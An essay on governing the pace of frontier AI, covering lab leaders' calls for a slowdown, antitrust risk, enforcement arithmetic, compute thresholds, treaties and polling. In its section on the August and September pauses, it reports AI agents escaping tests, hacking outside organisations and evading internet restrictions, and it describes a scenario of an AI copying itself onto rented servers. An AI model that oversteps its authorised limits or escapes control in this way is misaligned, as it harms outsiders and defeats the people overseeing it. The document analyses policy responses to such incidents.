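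Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported a slower pace. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), however, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

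Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate, but Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to begin its safety work. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a pact among competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Within eight days of the essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

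Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Antitrust law can't explain everything the companies have failed to do, because it restricts agreements between competitors and doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself. Companies also wouldn't need an agreement with each other to obey a cap passed by Congress. Amodei seems to recognise this. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that regulation of all US frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

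### The pauses of August and September

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus in July that it was too risky for any single lab to "pull the brake alone". Within weeks, two labs had briefly done so.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this part of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it worked on new safeguards, according to The Indian Express. On 3 September, it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

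Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing all other training of its most capable models and any testing or use of them with tools. OpenAI then shelved the October release of a successor to Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

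So a leading developer can stop for at least a couple of weeks while its competitors continue. But these pauses are weak evidence of whether it would stop for other people's sake, because an escaped agent also harms the company that built it. Suppose a two-week pause costs a company $500 million in lost ground, and another escape would cost it $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. If the pause cuts the chance of an escape by 30 percentage points, it saves the company $600 million on average, so the company should pause whatever its rivals do. If an escape would also do $20 billion of damage to other people that the company would not have to pay for, a much longer pause might be good for society, but the company would have no commercial reason to agree to one.

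On this account, we should expect companies to pause after incidents, restrict the work that went wrong and resume once they think they have fixed it. This is roughly what happened in August. Pausing like this is similar to wearing a mask partly to protect oneself, and a free rider would do it too.

The companies have also obeyed limits that, unlike the pauses, they didn't choose. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about what it could do. However, a training run is much easier to hide than a model's release.

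### Moral and commercial allies

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle observed that two different groups benefit from a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking on the Sabbath is wrong, and bootleggers benefit because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supply the public argument, while the bootleggers have a reason to care how politicians write the law. The Baptists may still be right about drink, but the bootleggers' profits are a reason to read the law's details carefully.

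In the same year, Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* showed how a company can gain from a rule it has to obey. The company profits if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own cost per unit. Suppose compulsory audits cost every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. The small company may have to raise its prices or close, and the large one can then charge more.

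The American Conservative accuses Anthropic of wanting to be regulated, arguing that heavy regulation would strangle new companies. But Anthropic's proposal would mostly bind Anthropic and its large competitors. *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers test their models, publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. The Decoder reports that a government agency could also block dangerous models, and that the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and are big businesses, for instance because they earn over $500 million from AI. A company trying to crush startups would be unlikely to exempt them. Still, Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether similar exemptions in California and New York spare them the costs of regulation.

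Other requests fit the accusation better. According to Willison, Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of someone else's model. This would burden competitors that copy Claude, with almost no burden on Anthropic. The company says it has never advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download. The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to criticise its client. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes under the control of the companies it is supposed to regulate.

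### Why a leader might want a cap

A cap could help a leading developer even if it raised nobody's costs, because competitors would find it harder to overtake that developer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

In an invented example, two developers care only about money. The leader earns $10 billion and the follower $4 billion. Each can spend $2 billion on a larger training run. If both do, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one does, it finishes first for certain. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are:

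| | Follower trains | Follower stops |
|---|---|---|
| Leader trains | Leader 5, follower 5 | Leader 8, follower 4 |
| Leader stops | Leader 4, follower 8 | Leader 10, follower 4 |

The follower earns more by training, whatever the leader does. The leader earns more by training if the follower trains (5 instead of 4) and by stopping if the follower stops (10 instead of 8). So the leader can truthfully say that it would stop if its competitor did, although it doesn't care about safety. A cap that stopped both would raise the leader's profit from 5 to 10 and reduce the follower's from 5 to 4. It would also raise their combined profit from 10 to 14, which is why antitrust lawyers are suspicious of such agreements.

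The example explains why Amodei might want a slowdown and Zuckerberg might not. It explains Musk less well, since his company is also behind but he wrote "Dario is right". His agreement may have been sincere, or it may just have been easy to post. The example also doesn't explain why Amodei asked the US Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead. However, that was a request for safety rules, and he asked for a slowdown after his own company had taken the lead.

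Perhaps developers ask for limits because they don't expect to get them. Like Brennan and Lomasky's voters, a company can express noble sentiments at little risk to itself if governments are certain to refuse. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But those responses came after Amodei's essay, so they can't show that he expected them.

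We can learn more from bills that had a chance of becoming law. In August 2024 California's legislature was about to pass SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying such rules should come from the federal government. Amodei wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later, Anthropic endorsed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act before the governor signed it. OpenAI has since published its own blueprint for federal rules, including outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) published a commentary warning that the blueprint's main requirements depend on steps it doesn't spell out.

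In February 2026 Anthropic also announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given money to an opposing group, Leading the Future. Anthropic's support for regulation goes beyond public statements, but companies also spend money on laws that will make them richer. Neither California bill would have capped training, so a company could support both and still oppose a cap.

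The three explanations differ most clearly about events that haven't happened yet:

| Event | Free rider | Needs assurance | Wants a commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors provably stop, with no law | Keeps training | Stops | Stops if it leads, trains if it follows |
| A cap is in force but inspections lapse | Breaks it | Obeys while competitors do | Obeys if it leads, breaks it if it follows |
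| The company loses its lead | Still wants a cap | Still wants a cap | Turns against it |

The evidence so far is consistent with an assurance structure for at least some employees, who had little to gain commercially from saying that they wanted everyone to slow down, though many own shares in their companies and so may have had something to gain. For the companies, it is hard to tell a wish for assurance from the self-interest of a company that is ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead requires the least sacrifice when its lead is large, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps a section of commitments related to competitors. If Amodei kept asking for a binding slowdown after another developer overtook Anthropic, the commercial explanation would seem much weaker.

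## Would a limit deter, at home and abroad?

A developer that would stop if its rivals stopped gains little from a law that binds only half of them. Similarly, on the restraint view, a voter wants a limit because it reduces the harm that other people do to her, so she should care less about a limit that few of them have to obey or that they can break without much risk.

### When the law covers only some of the activity

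In the equal-stakes model, a limit covered everyone and everyone obeyed it. Now suppose that the law covers only a share, c, of the activity, and that a fraction, m, of every cut reappears where the law doesn't apply, which is called leakage. For example, an office worker's city might limit how much employees may use AI tools. If most of the people she competes with work in other cities, c is low. If local firms respond by sending their AI-heavy work to those cities, m is high.

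People under the law do L and everyone else would do 1 anyway, so the average activity that harms her is

1 − c(1 − m)(1 − L).

Raising L slightly changes her payoff by 1 − L − hc(1 − m). She therefore votes for

L = 1 − hc(1 − m).

With h at 0.6, this gives:

| Share covered, c | Leakage, m | Limit she votes for | Her gain from that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.045 |
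| 0.3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.011 |

The last two limits are close to no limit. Her gain also shrinks faster than coverage does, so a law that covers 30% of the activity gives her only 9% of the benefit of full coverage. If inspectors cost each person 0.02 in taxes, the first two limits would be worth having and the last two would not. If the city covered 30% of the activity but offered her only the strict limit of 0.4, she would give up 0.18 of her own benefit to avoid 0.108 of harm, so she would vote no.

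Under a cap on large training runs, a citizen would lose only what she gains from developers' work. Suppose she gains 0.2 from each unit of activity at home and loses 0.6 from each unit anywhere. If a share m of the activity cut at home leaks abroad, each unit cut reduces her losses by 0.6 × (1 − m) and her gains by 0.2, so she supports the cap as long as m is less than two-thirds. The share of developers covered doesn't affect her choice, because a law that covers few of them also takes little from her. Leakage matters even more if foreign developers are careless. If a unit of activity abroad does twice as much harm as a unit at home, she stops supporting the cap once a third of the cut leaks, and at one half the cap no longer reduces harm.

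In this arithmetic, harm adds up unit by unit, but people who fear losing control of AI are worried about a disaster that a single developer could cause. If three countries each had an independent 10% chance of causing one, the total risk would be 27%, and stopping one country would reduce it to 19%, so a law that covered only some countries would still help a lot. But if disaster follows as soon as anyone reaches a certain level of capability, stopping one country only delays it until the next one gets there. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that assumption, an American cap that China ignored would postpone the disaster by roughly seven months.

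Many Americans think China is ahead in AI, so they would expect an American law to leave the most advanced developers free to continue. When the Pew Research Center asked in June 2026 which country was more advanced in AI development, 31% of men and 41% of women said China, while 18% of men and 7% of women said the United States.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Even at home, a cap covers a developer only on paper if breaking it pays. Suppose a company would gain $500 million by exceeding the cap, and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding out. If the company keeps the gain either way, a penalty deters it only when

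10% × penalty > $500 million,

so the penalty has to be above $5 billion. If the government also takes back the gain whenever it catches the company, $4.5 billion is enough.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million. If a prohibited training run were worth $500 million to the company and had a 10% chance of being detected, the expected fine would be $60 million. The fine would deter the company only if the chance of detection were above 83%.

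The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, which uses these fines to enforce duties such as testing and reporting. Skipping a safety test probably saves a company far less than $500 million. The European Commission can also demand that a company withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost the provider more than the fine.

A legislature that did want to enforce a cap could raise the fine, but this would add deterrence only up to a point, since a company that would go bankrupt paying $5 billion has no more to fear from $50 billion. The 20-year prison sentences in the Sanders–Casar bill would instead threaten executives and engineers, most of whom would receive very little of the $500 million. A large run also involves many employees who could report it. If 100 of them know that the run is illegal and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 63% chance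 that at least one will.

### Why people who break a law don't report each other

Those employees might keep quiet if they had broken the law themselves. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) models laws that depend on private reports. Each person chooses how much of an activity to do and then works with a random partner. She has her own preferred amount but also wants to be close to what her partner does, and everyone else's activity harms her. The law sets an upper limit on the activity. The government discovers some violations itself and learns of the others only when a partner reports them. A partner who is also breaking the law won't report, because an investigation would expose her too.

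Breaking the law therefore becomes safer as more people do it. To put this in terms of the company with $500 million to gain, suppose that its partners are its chip suppliers and the cloud companies that rent it computing power, that each violation involves one of them, and that the government catches 10% of violations unaided. Every partner who obeys the law reports a violation. The chance of getting caught is then

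10% + 90% × (share of partners who obey).

| Share of partners who obey | Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | $610 million |
| 50% | 55% | $910 million |
| 20% | 28% | $1.8 billion |
| None | 10% | $5 billion |

The maximum European penalty of $600 million would deter the company if at least 82% of its partners obeyed the limit, but it would be far too small if few of them did.

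The same law can have two outcomes. Either everyone obeys, so anyone who broke the law would expect to be reported, or many people break it and few are reported. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a large enough fine rules out the second outcome. With a small increase in the fine, fewer people break the law, but those who still break it do so by a wider margin, because the mildest offenders now obey and the rest expect to deal with serious offenders.

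How quickly a government tightens a law matters too. In a second version of the model, each generation works with the one before it. If the government suddenly sets a limit far below what people are used to, the whole next generation breaks it, because their older partners are used to the higher level and don't want to force them down. Some of the law-breaking persists. If the government lowers the limit to the same level in small steps, everyone obeys at each step. Acemoglu and Jackson prove this only for societies where official enforcement is weak and people care much more about matching their partners than about their own tastes. They illustrate the general idea with duelling. Louis XIII banned it in France in 1626, but the authorities relied on participants and witnesses to report duels, and French officers were still fighting thousands of them at the end of the century.

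A sudden ban on AI in homework could fail in the same way. Nearly all the teenagers in Bursztyn and colleagues' study already used AI, and a student who uses a chatbot is unlikely to report a classmate for it. Whether a cap on training runs would fail this way depends largely on where the government sets it. If the cap were just above the largest run so far, nobody would be breaking the law on the first day. But developers want to train larger models every year, so a fixed cap would fall further and further below what they would choose.

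Some proposed compute thresholds are very low. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models above thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A home graphics card that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would cross the lowest of these in about four months, so that rule would bind hobbyists and university laboratories as well as AI companies. Acemoglu and Jackson also found that a law that is much too strict can weaken a different law, because people who have broken the first one avoid investigators. A laboratory that had crossed the threshold without permission might hesitate to report a company whose run was 100,000 times larger. An amnesty for people who report would help both the laboratory and an engineer who had worked on an illegal run.

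### What inspectors could see

A large training run is hard to hide, so governments would not have to rely entirely on informers. The run needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers, and a data center that uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat.

Scholefield and colleagues describe several ways to use this. Chip makers could report who buys their products, and cloud companies could report how much computation each customer uses. Customs and financial records could reveal where chips went, while satellites and infrared cameras could look for undeclared data centers. Inspectors could visit a site when one country suspected another of cheating, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Engineers could also build chips that reveal their location or detect when someone links them into an unauthorized cluster. That would be the most direct method, but Scholefield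 and colleagues rate it the least feasible because it needs more research and owners might have to modify or replace their existing chips. They rate customs and financial intelligence the most feasible.

All of this becomes harder as developers learn to do more with less computation. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year, and one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training the model in 100 days would now take about 29,000 chips, in a building that uses as much electricity as a town. In five years it would take about 120 chips, which would fit in a few racks in an office basement. A government can lower the threshold to keep up, and some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want to revise it every couple of months. But every reduction gives inspectors more runs to watch and brings more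 people under the law.

Researchers also disagree about whether a threshold should count only the main training run or also the computation that developers use afterwards to improve and operate the model. If it counts only the main run, developers can stay under it by doing more of the work later. Finke also points out that a cap on computation doesn't stop AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that developers can still train.

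A pause can become more fragile with time even if both sides respect it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two countries that stop advancing AI but keep accumulating computing power. Suppose that at the start of the pause, a secret project would need 24 months to reach the frontier where both had agreed to stop. If computing power doubles every year, the same project would take 12 months if it started a year later, and 6 months a year after that. If the other country needs nine months to discover the project and respond, the agreement starts out safe but becomes unsafe within two years. The paper applies this reasoning to Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. It also concludes that the available time runs down faster when the two countries are more alike.

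### Treaties, outsiders and exits

In one scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an AI system escapes its developer and copies itself onto rented servers. The American and Chinese governments recognise that it would be best to stop racing, but each worries that the other will continue, so they agree to restrict the size of new training runs. The two states have an assurance problem, which a treaty could solve if each could see that the other was complying.

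Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate models above a compute threshold. Some add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and a few add a third, above which nobody could. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that is milder than a cap. Government AI safety institutes would audit models above a threshold, and member states would have to pause development of any model the institutes judged too dangerous. The treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory.

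Scholefield and colleagues think that their recommended treaty, which has no terms for withdrawal, would need both the United States and China to be effective. To attract other countries, they favour sharing the benefits of AI and using trade as an incentive. In one of the plans they review, an international organisation certifies countries that meet its standards, and those countries must restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This would discourage developers from moving to uncertified countries, because they would lose customers in the certified ones.

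Finke pays much more attention to how a treaty would end. Its members would be the NATO countries and China, while some countries outside it would have some ability to develop frontier AI, though much less. For five years, members would cap the computation used in training while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the cap. If members couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could also leave at four months' notice after "extraordinary events".

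Finke intends the withdrawal clause for a case in which an outside country obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center for them. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, which took about four months. Finke would omit the clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

The clause protects members from outsiders but gives them less assurance about one another, since any member could decide that some event was extraordinary enough to justify leaving. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union, citing the danger of attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a year later, and many members still don't accept that it had the right to leave.

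A state that broke Finke's treaty without leaving it might face little penalty. Finke assumes that members can't switch off each other's data centers, so a violator would mainly lose its reputation. That could be enough to deter a state that would rather not race, but probably not one that expected a decisive military advantage. Such a state would be in a similar position to the company facing a $600 million fine.

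### Would people support a limit that other countries ignored?

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv come closest to testing this in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. Between June and August 2024, they surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China. Respondents chose between pairs of invented international agreements, which varied at random in how many countries took part (40, 80, 120 or 160), who wrote the proposal, how members would enforce it and which AI problem it dealt with. Their strongest preference was for agreements with more countries, and they also favoured some of the enforcement mechanisms.

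This suggests that people care whether other countries join. It doesn't suggest that they would oppose a limit if others stayed out, because every option was an international agreement and nobody had to say whether their own country should act alone. The proposals also said how many countries would join, but not which ones. An agreement between just the United States and China would restrain most frontier training, while one among 160 other countries would restrain very little. The agreements dealt with matters such as user data, job losses and autonomous weapons, so they would have bound companies and armies that use AI, including many that never train a large model.

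In their seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether rules should be national or international. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The American and Chinese results fit the restraint view poorly, because citizens of the two leading AI powers have each other's developers to worry about and might be expected to want international rules most.

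Perhaps they don't expect China to obey. A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. People in other countries also tend to distrust China on AI. Across 25 countries the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, a median of 60% did not trust China to regulate AI effectively, while 27% did. If someone would accept a limit only if China kept to it, China's signature won't win her support unless she believes China will comply. Better verification might therefore win more support for a treaty than adding more countries would.

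American polls that mention China have mixed results. CBS News found in September 2026 that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China, but that people also tended to want development to slow down. Both are most likely to happen if China slows down too. In the America's New Majority Project poll, the share who favoured developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33% after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership. But a majority in the Change Research poll that Swartz describes wanted stricter rules even if China took the lead.

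The AP-NORC survey of September 2026 also suggests that many people consider competing with China less important than keeping AI under human control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, objected to the reasoning "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it", so her support for limits evidently doesn't depend on what China does.

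A person can reasonably support some rules whatever China does and others only if China joins. A law against unfair hiring software protects American job applicants even if Chinese employers use the same software, because the law covers every employer who could harm them. A cap on training runs without China could still leave Americans exposed to a dangerous model trained there. A voter who wants "stricter rules" regardless of China may be thinking of rules like the one on hiring software. None of these surveys measured support for a cap on training runs both with and without China, so they can't show how many people would support it only if China joined.

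Voters may also want to restrain other countries without a treaty. In a 2024 survey reported by TIME, 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Or voters may want to prepare for a race while trying to avoid it. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 survey report, Americans weakly agreed that their country should invest more in military AI and also work with China to avoid an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. People who wanted cooperation were hardly less likely than others to want the investment. A government could try to do both, but China might then take the investment as a sign that the United States did not intend to stop.
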